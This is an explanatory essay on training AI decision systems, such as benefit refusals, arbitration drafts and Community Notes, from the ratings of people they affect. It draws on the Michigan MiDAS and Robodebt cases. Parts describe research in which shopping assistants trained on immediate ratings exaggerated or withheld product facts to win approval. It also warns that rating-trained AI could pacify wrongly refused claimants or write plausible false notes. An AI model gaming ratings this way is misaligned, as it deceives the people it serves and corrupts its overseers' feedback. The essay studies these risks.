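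Psychologists have studied procedural justice, the perceived fairness of the way an authority reaches a decision, since the 1970s. John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker found in laboratory disputes that people thought a procedure fairer when they controlled how their side of the case was presented, even if someone else made the decision. Later work, much of it by the psychologist Tom Tyler, found that neutrality, respectful treatment and signs that the official is trying to do the right thing also make a procedure seem fairer. A refusal letter could show most of these qualities by describing the claimant's argument and explaining why it failed.

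Researchers disagree about how much procedure matters compared with the result. Tyler's interviews with people who had dealt with police and courts suggested that fair treatment often mattered more than winning. But these interviews share a weakness with the DWP survey, because people who accept a decision may remember the procedure as fairer. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues used experiments that varied the procedure and the result separately. Fair procedures increased people's acceptance of decisions, but getting the result they wanted increased it far more. The experiments are better evidence of what an agency can achieve by changing its letters, though many used imagined decisions.

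Procedural ratings also carry a risk for people whom the agency has refused by mistake. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a work target. Some could comment before the experimenter set the target, some only after it was final, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did, although their comments could not change the target.

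A benefits agency could exploit this effect without intending to. If it trained its AI on procedural ratings, the AI might learn to invite comments that nobody reads, because claimants feel better after making them. The legal scholar Robert MacCoun reviewed this worry in a 2005 article that called procedural fairness a "double-edged sword", since courtesy can make people accept a decision they ought to fight.

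That is no reason to be rude to claimants, but a clear explanation can help them spot a mistake, which courtesy alone can't do. If Helen's letter lists a £2,000 compensation payment as savings and includes the rule that recent compensation is exempt, she can see that the agency got it wrong.

The agency could find out which effect a new letter has by combining appeals with the random rechecks described earlier. Rechecks would identify a sample of right and wrong refusals, and the agency could then check who in each group appealed. A good letter should reduce appeals mainly among people the agency correctly refused. If appeals fall just as much among people the agency wrongly refused, the letter is pacifying them, even if they rate it highly.

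### Appeals as training labels

An appeal turns a complaint into something close to an independent check. A judge looks at the evidence, rules on the refusal and usually gives reasons. Developers could use the rulings as training labels, counting a refusal as correct if the judge upheld it and as an error if the judge overturned it. Helen's anger at a correct refusal would then not get it labelled an error, because she would lose the appeal.

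A judge's reasons can be as useful as the ruling. When a judge overturns a refusal because the agency counted exempt compensation, the agency learns which rule needs fixing, information it couldn't get from a thumbs-down.

Claimants choose whether to appeal, so appeal rulings are a poor guide to how often a benefits agency is wrong. Suppose two agencies each refuse 1,000 people, 100 people at each agency appeal, and judges overturn 50 of those 100 refusals. The first agency wrongly refused 100 people, and half of them appealed. The second wrongly refused 500, but only a tenth of them appealed, perhaps because its letters were confusing. The two agencies have the same appeal results, although their error rates are 10% and 50%.

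Reweighting only partly solves the problem for appeals. It works for random rechecks because the developer sets the chance of a check, but the developer has to estimate each claimant's chance of appealing. If some people never appeal, for example because the notice went to an old address, reweighting can't make up for their absence from the data.

Appeals also mostly miss wrongful grants. One exception is American unemployment insurance, where a former employer can protest that a worker should not have received benefits, so someone other than the claimant has a reason to report a wrongful grant.

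A successful appeal does not necessarily mean that the original decision was careless. Helen might mention the compensation payment for the first time at her hearing. The judge should then award the benefit, even though the model correctly applied the rules to the claim it was given. The model should be trained to ask about compensation before refusing, not to grant similar claims.

Appeal rulings also arrive late, so a developer who retrains a model every month may be learning from mistakes an older version made a year ago, while appeals against the current version's decisions are still waiting to be heard.

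### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Benefit agencies can avoid giving in to claimants by putting very little weight on their objections. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency did this with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which began making fraud findings in October 2013.

The agency had reasons to be stricter. According to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024), it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. It had also failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. A consultant advised it to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination" because the penalty seemed too harsh. Prendergast's model would predict some reluctance of this kind, and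 the consultant was right to think it could be costly.

*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS worked. The system compared the earnings that employers reported with what claimants had said. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If the claimant did not reply in time, the system recorded a finding of intentional fraud.

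Replying did not necessarily help, because certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS could not assess intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake. After a fraud finding, it billed the claimant for the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS could start taking their tax refunds, and the agency could take part of their wages.

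Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, and a year later it found her guilty of fraud because she had not answered. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and leaving letters unread, so the failure to communicate was partly hers, but leaving an email unread is very weak evidence of fraud.

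Claimants could ask the agency to reconsider, appeal to an administrative law judge, ask that judge for a rehearing, go to an appeals commission and finally go to court, according to a 2023 ruling reproduced by FindLaw as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. But many learned of the accusation only after the deadline, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason.

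An AI developer who counted objections would have had the same difficulty. MiDAS treated silence as proof of guilt, even when the person had never received the letter. A system trained on appeals might treat the same silence as proof that the decision was correct.

### Warnings from people who did object

Claimants who managed to appeal usually did well. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the state's auditor found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them. They reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92%, so not all of those findings were proven errors. Judges upheld the agency in 21% of appeals that did not involve fraud. The appeals backlog reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

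Government Technology quotes an April 2014 ruling in which a judge blamed a fraud finding on a "glitch" in MiDAS. The agency kept making automatic fraud findings for another 15 months.

The agency's former director Stephen Geskey, who later worked on MiDAS policy, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that it was unclear which director had received the advice. Another manager testified that he and Geskey had looked into whether the agency was treating all overpayments as fraud and found that it was not. The director at the time, Sharon Moffet-Massey, said she was unaware of any real problems. She turned off the automatic findings in August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often.

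The agency then reviewed its old cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported that 93% of the fraud findings the computer had made on its own were wrong. People had been involved in about 28,000 other cases, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. Human involvement helped less than one might hope, perhaps because staff could apply the same rules as the computer, such as treating an unanswered letter as fraud.

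These error rates are for findings of fraud, not findings that the agency had overpaid someone. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, accepted that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake. Someone in that position might owe some money back but not a fraud penalty.

Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) describes the completed review of 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. The 85% reversal rate it gives probably applies only to the cases the computer decided alone, since the agency confirmed many of the others.

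Carr describes people who lost homes and cars, went bankrupt and later failed credit checks, and refunds did not undo this damage. In January 2017 a federal judge halted collections except where staff had reviewed the case and confirmed the fraud. The state agreed in 2022 to pay a further $20 million, and Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that a court gave final approval in January 2024 to the payment, which was for about 3,200 people. The average was roughly $6,250 each before legal fees. Many others were left out because eligibility depended partly on when the state had first taken a person's money (Michigan Public, 2022).

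MiDAS used fixed rules and was not trained on ratings, but it is a useful warning about the opposite mistake from capitulation. A developer may discount complaints because most should come from people who were correctly refused, but this is true only if most refusals are correct. When 93% of a system's findings are wrong, almost every complaint is justified, and complaints may be the developer's only sign that anything has changed.

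A simple precaution is to track complaints and successful appeals per refusal instead of in total. If an agency refuses twice as many people with the same accuracy, complaints should roughly double, but the rate per refusal should stay about the same. A sudden rise in that rate, or in the share of appeals that succeed, is a reason to recheck decisions before collecting money. Tracking these rates would not help if people never learned that the agency had decided against them.

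The agency's own judgment would also have been biased, so it could not have served as an independent replacement for claimants' ratings. Carr lists raising revenue among the aims of MiDAS. An agency that is short of money and can charge a penalty of four times the overpayment has a stake in finding fraud, just as a claimant has a stake in keeping the benefit.

Strictness didn't make the agency good at recognising fraud either. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency, which had wrongly accused tens of thousands of people, later paid billions of dollars to actual fraudsters during the COVID-19 pandemic.

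### Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar mistake in its Robodebt scheme between 2015 and 2019. The scheme compared people's benefit records with the tax office's records of their annual income. If someone did not supply payslips, it could spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the result.

This gave badly wrong results for people with irregular work. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in half a year and was unemployed for the other half. Averaging assigns them A$1,000 every fortnight, so they appear to have hidden that income each time they claimed. Michigan's consultant had recommended a similar method when neither the employer nor the claimant provided credible earnings figures.

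Recipients had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips several years old. Some appealed, and from 2017 members of Australia's appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department neither challenged those rulings in court nor changed its general practice. The rulings were also unpublished, so they did little to help other recipients. In training terms, the department had accurate labels and corrected individual cases, but did not update the system that produced the errors.

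The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The scheme has no equivalent of Michigan's 93%, because a debt that rested on averaging alone was invalid even if the person had been overpaid. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he put the invalid debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government refunded the roughly A$751 million it had collected and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A royal commission that reported in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

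Ignoring affected raters therefore harms people too, and they can be harder to notice than the people harmed by giving in to raters. A wrongful fraud finding can make someone lose their home, whereas a wrongful grant costs each taxpayer a fraction of a penny. An agency that has decided not to listen to complaints may take years to discover that the fraud finding was wrong.

### AI systems that now draft decisions

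Language models have begun to draft rulings that only people used to write. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2025) describes a system for construction disputes. In arbitration, two sides agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute with a binding ruling, called an award. The association made the system available on 3 November 2025 for two-party disputes that can be settled from documents, without witnesses. Both sides must agree to use it.

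The AI first summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties correct any mistakes. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and revises before making the final decision. According to the American Arbitration Association, parties can comment on the summaries for the arbitrator to consider, but never see the AI's analysis or draft award. They can therefore correct the AI's account of their case before they know who has won. A builder might still complain that a summary is unfair, but the complaint can't be a reaction to the AI recommending a ruling for the other side.

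The association says it trained the system on real construction awards and refined it with the help of experts. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator*, a law firm's account, adds that the refinement used examples labelled by experts. There is no public evidence that the parties' ratings train the AI, though the association's descriptions are short and partly promotional, so they don't rule this out. The arbitrators and experts whose work they mention as sources of training were all supposed to be neutral.

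Past awards are a better guide than the loser's opinion, though a model that imitates them will also copy arbitrators' habits and mistakes. The association could improve on this by training the model on the human arbitrator's corrections. But those corrections might be less independent than they appear, because an arbitrator who starts from a persuasive draft may accept an error they would not have made alone.

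There is very little evidence yet of how well the system performs. Quinn Emanuel (2026), another law firm, reported that the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The association advertises savings of at least 35% in cost and 20–25% in time, but it has not published how often the human arbitrator changes the draft. Courts may also limit how far arbitrators can rely on such drafts. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an arbitration award for excessive reliance on AI.

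Public agencies are trying similar tools. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that Nevada had hired Google to build a system that would read transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and recommend a ruling to a human official. If other agencies used these rulings as training labels, they would partly be training one AI on another's recommendations. In January 2026 the federal agency CMS began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should cover certain treatments. A clinician must approve each refusal, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. There is no public evidence that either system learns from the ratings of people it rules against. In the Medicare trial, the more obvious danger is that the companies have a financial reason to refuse too much.

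Even if the AI arbitrator isn't trained on ratings, the parties' opinions could influence it through the market. Gujarat's factories could hire whichever auditor gave them good readings, and businesses can likewise decline an arbitrator they expect to lose to. But both sides must agree to use the AI arbitrator, so a reputation for favouring builders would drive away their clients. Benefit claimants can't refuse in this way, and neither can the taxpayers on the other side.

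## Ratings taken before the decision, after its consequences, or from both sides

A benefits agency normally asks for Helen's rating straight after refusing her claim, when she knows what she has lost but little about what will follow. It also asks only her. Instead of correcting such ratings statistically, the agency could ask people before they know which side of a decision they are on, ask again after the consequences, or ask the other side as well.

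### Reading the case before learning one's side

Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, gave pairs of participants the testimony from a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they had read the same material. Before negotiating, each privately wrote down a fair settlement and a prediction of what the judge had awarded. Although a close prediction earned a bonus, the motorcyclists' predictions averaged about $14,500 more than the drivers', which showed that taking a side had changed participants' beliefs as well as their wishes.

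In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues then told some pairs their roles before they read the case and others only afterwards.

| When participants learned their side | Gap between the two sides' predictions | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the case | $18,555 | 28% |
| After reading the case | $6,936 | 6% |

The gap fell by nearly two-thirds, and the rest may be partly due to chance. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews this research and concludes that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. For example, someone who already knows they are the motorcyclist reads the driver's testimony looking for flaws.

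The bias also appears outside lawsuits. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* that it strongly predicted how long simulated strikes lasted. Babcock and Loewenstein report a similar bias in real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

Helen can't read her case before she knows which side she is on, because she knows her savings when she applies. An agency could instead ask people who have not yet claimed anything to judge sample cases. Many of them could accept a savings limit that they would resent once it cost them money. Their answers would help the agency choose a rule or a style of letter, but would not show whether it had added up Helen's accounts correctly. People with £50,000 in the bank would also know roughly which side they will be on.

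Asking early is more promising for denials that protect the person. A bank could ask new customers whether it should block a payment that looks like a scam even if they insist on making it. A customer who says yes has endorsed the block before a scammer has talked to them. The bank still has to work out which payments are scams, and it should not treat a yes from years ago as approval of every mistaken block.

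Another remedy works on people who already know their side. In a later lawsuit experiment that Babcock and Loewenstein review, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4% when participants first listed the weaknesses in their own case. An agency could ask Helen for the best argument against her claim before asking what she thinks of the refusal. It would probably also do better to ask her whether an independent judge would uphold the refusal than how satisfied she is, since she can expect to lose and still be unhappy. But the participants in these experiments were playing for small sums, and someone who needs the money for rent may be harder to persuade.

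### Showing the rater what happened next

Real consequences can take months to appear, and no developer should let people lose their savings to find out which advice was bad. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the consequences instead. Some of these researchers later studied the shopping assistant that invented product features.

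They also used a shopping assistant. A language model plays a customer with one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer asks the assistant about three products, whose full details only the assistant can see, and then buys one or leaves. In ordinary training, the customer rates the assistant at that point. In the hindsight version, a model first simulates what the customer discovers after the purchase, such as that the television is not 8K, and then the customer rates the assistant.

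A customer who rates the assistant immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess by exaggerating. If the customer sees a simulated outcome before rating, that outcome need not depend on anything the assistant said, so a false promise no longer gets a better rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because the assistant cannot benefit from errors it cannot influence.

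The researchers scored each visit to measure whether customers were better off. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored 1 if it was the cheapest suitable one and less otherwise. With one small model, Llama-2-7B, training on immediate ratings produced an average of −0.71, so most customers were buying products without the feature they required. Training on hindsight ratings produced 0.18. When they replaced the large model that simulated outcomes with the assistant's own, much weaker model, the average was still 0.12.

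They then tested two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. The participants rated the assistant after the conversation, and buyers rated it again after learning whether the product met their requirement.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
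| Average score for the visit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people could barely tell the two assistants apart, so a developer who compared them on immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

This is strong evidence that hindsight helps against false promises, at least in a simple shop, but it is less direct evidence about refusals, because people in the study who bought nothing received no further information. If the assistant correctly told a customer that no television in the shop was 8K and the customer went home without one, nothing showed them that they had avoided a bad purchase. A patient who is refused an antibiotic for a cold likewise sees nothing afterwards to show that the refusal was right.

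Liang and colleagues report a related failure in which an assistant trained with hindsight told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although the shop had another for $770. The dishwasher met the requirement, so a customer who learned only about that purchase had no reason to complain. The researchers also tried giving the simulated customer information about all the products, which would reveal the cheaper option, but real customers rarely have that information.

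For a refusal, the simulation would have to show what would have happened if the AI had said yes. Suppose a bank's AI blocks ten transfers, three of them to swindlers. All ten customers are angry at first. If they later learn the truth, three are grateful and seven are still angry, so the ratings separate good blocks from bad ones. But if the bank relies on a simulator that wrongly shows eight swindlers instead of three, eight customers will approve, and training will make the AI block more innocent payments. The AI will learn from that error even though it did not cause it and can't manipulate it. Simulated hindsight about refusals therefore needs checking against real cases, such as payments that customers managed to make through another bank.

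### When hindsight agrees with the claimant

The theory behind *RLHS* also shows why the method would not help with Helen. If a rater sees $N$ steps of consequences, the comparison between two versions of an AI can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst results possible in one step, and $\gamma$ is how much each step counts compared with the one before. If results range from 0 to 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a whole future is worth at most 10. The rating can be off by up to 3.1 after ten steps of hindsight, and by less than 0.05 after fifty. With enough hindsight, the rating gets arbitrarily close to the true value.

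But that is the value to the rater. Say a wrongful grant would give Helen £4,000. If the agency discovers the mistake, she repays it all and suffers hardship that she would pay £1,000 to avoid. On average, the grant is still better for her unless the chance of discovery is above 80%. A perfectly accurate simulation would usually show that she was right to want the money.

Ratings given in hindsight could still help with the wording of the letter, since Helen would presumably mark down a letter that said "on hold" once she learned that the agency had refused her claim.

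### How Community Notes scores a note

On the social network X, formerly Twitter, volunteers can write a short note saying that a post is misleading and giving a source. Such a note is a decision against the post, and people who share the poster's politics may dislike it even if it is accurate. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful.

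Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) explain the scoring in *Birdwatch*, which was the feature's original name. Their model predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The first term, $\mu$, is a baseline for all ratings, and $i_u$ is how generous the rater tends to be. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ stand for the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The note's score, $i_n$, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain.

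The system estimates every term from the pattern of ratings, without any information about which side each rater is on. The factor that emerges closely follows political leaning.

Suppose 80 raters have a factor of +1 and 20 have a factor of −1. All are equally generous ($i_u = 0$), and the baseline is 0.2. All 100 rate two notes.

| | Found helpful by the 80 | Found helpful by the 20 | Found helpful overall | Note's factor, $f_n$ | Note's score, $i_n$ |
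|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Note B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.55 |

Note A wins a simple vote. But in the model, its popularity comes from the match between its viewpoint and the larger group's, so it scores only 0.30. The 2022 rules required at least 0.40, so X would show Note B but not Note A.

The example leaves out the real system's penalty on large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on the scores and other intercepts as on the factors, so the model attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible. This makes X cautious about showing notes, but it also limits the score of any note with few ratings.

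In a survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues compared this method with an older rule that selected any note with at least 84% helpful ratings. Compared with people who saw no note, those who saw a note chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post, and those who saw one chosen by the older rule were 22% less likely. Republicans' opinion of the notes improved more than Democrats' did. The researchers worked for Twitter and the survey used only 38 notes, but the result suggests that seeking agreement across sides did not make the notes too mild to inform readers.

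Agreement takes time, however. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) says that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has already happened.

### Who would sit on the other side of a benefit claim?

This method removes a bias only if some raters don't share it, so it would fail badly if a benefits agency applied it to claimants' ratings alone. Claimants all prefer to be paid, so the model would find no opposing viewpoints and would score decisions to grant benefits highly for their apparently universal appeal.

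The agency could add taxpayers as raters. Suppose each side rates two possible responses to Helen's claim, with the same baseline of 0.2 and factors of +1 for claimants and −1 for taxpayers. The average ratings are invented.

| Response to an ineligible claim | Claimants | Taxpayers who know the facts | Score | Taxpayers who don't | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
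| Clear refusal | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Ratings from both sides are not enough if one side doesn't know the facts of the case. Taxpayers who know Helen's savings and the limit reject the grant, and the refusal wins because claimants dislike it only moderately. Taxpayers who know nothing about her are indifferent to both responses, so the claimants' preference decides the result.

The taxpayers also have to rate fairly. If they opposed every grant as firmly as claimants opposed every refusal, an eligible claim would score 0.30 whether the agency granted or refused it, and neither decision would reach the threshold.

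To inform the taxpayers properly, the agency would have to show them Helen's bank records. Showing the records to one trained person with nothing to gain would be cheaper and would expose her finances to fewer people. Ratings from both sides make more sense where no rule settles the matter and both parties know what happened, as when a buyer and a seller dispute a refund.

Many chatbot conversations have no second side to collect ratings from. When a bank blocks a payment to a scammer, the second side is the scammer, whose rating is useless. When a denial protects the person denied, often only that person's side matters, and ratings taken after the consequences work better than ratings from both sides.

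An agency should be wary of copying another feature of Community Notes. The 2022 version discarded ratings from people whose early ratings too often differed from the eventual result. This filter and a check on the notes that raters had written themselves together removed about half of all raters. The filter keeps out careless and malicious people, but in a benefits system it could also exclude the few claimants who had noticed that the agency was forgetting an exemption.

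### Training AI note writers on the ratings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes while people continued to do all the rating, and training the AI on those ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how various kinds of people would rate a draft and calculate the note's likely score, $i_n$, from those predictions. That score would be the reward, so a note that only one side rated highly would receive a low reward.

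The researchers, several of whom worked on Community Notes, warned that an AI trained this way might become very good at writing notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are false. It might also settle on a bland style that offends nobody. A false note can fool raters on both sides, and a method that rewards agreement will then reward the error.

X has since allowed AI to write notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes by their AI with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using more than 108,000 ratings. After adjusting for differences between raters and notes, they found that neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 10 points out of 100 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher.

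Li and Bakker's AI, which was not trained on ratings, used existing models with careful instructions, searched for evidence and filtered its drafts. An AI can therefore write notes with broad appeal without such training, which makes it harder to say what the training adds.

Better ratings did not clearly mean fewer errors, either. Raters with reservations about a note could say why, and they marked the AI's notes as incorrect about as often as the human ones (24% and 23%). They were more likely to say that the AI's notes were not needed, often because the AI had corrected a joke as if it were a serious claim.

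*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's own AI writer, which drafts notes with two models. X trained one of them on data about what people had found helpful. In June 2026 the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X went on to show, while using only 22% of the ratings.

Those figures are for a whole system that also chooses which posts to write about, filters its drafts and withdraws notes that are doing badly, so they don't isolate the effect of the training. The account of the training is brief, and the training may differ from the method Li and colleagues proposed.

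The withdrawals matter to anyone who wants an AI to stand by unpopular decisions. Every minute, a model uses the ratings so far to estimate whether a note is still likely to succeed. If it isn't, the system deletes the note, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, and the model takes raters' viewpoints into account. But an accurate note that one side will never accept counts as unlikely to succeed. Deleting it is close to giving in to that side, even though X would probably never have shown the note to the public. A benefits agency would be doing the same if it withdrew refusals that claimants were unlikely to accept.

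The notes that do appear seem reliable, at least on one subject. Miller and colleagues cite research by Matthew Allen and others, who found that 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. That research predates AI writers, so it cannot show whether training on ratings weakens the link between helpfulness and accuracy. It also covers a subject with many good sources.

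In February 2026 X began another experiment, in which an AI drafts a note and volunteers rate it and suggest changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 211,850 pieces of this feedback in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. The AI was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected a fact or added context, and it rarely adopted opinions about whether the post deserved a note. Revision made the notes more helpful, especially when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. But X showed these notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, partly because too few volunteers took part.

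A benefits agency has fewer people to recruit, because Helen has a strong reason to reply. If she writes that £2,000 of her savings was compensation for an injury, the agency can check that against her records, however she rates the decision.
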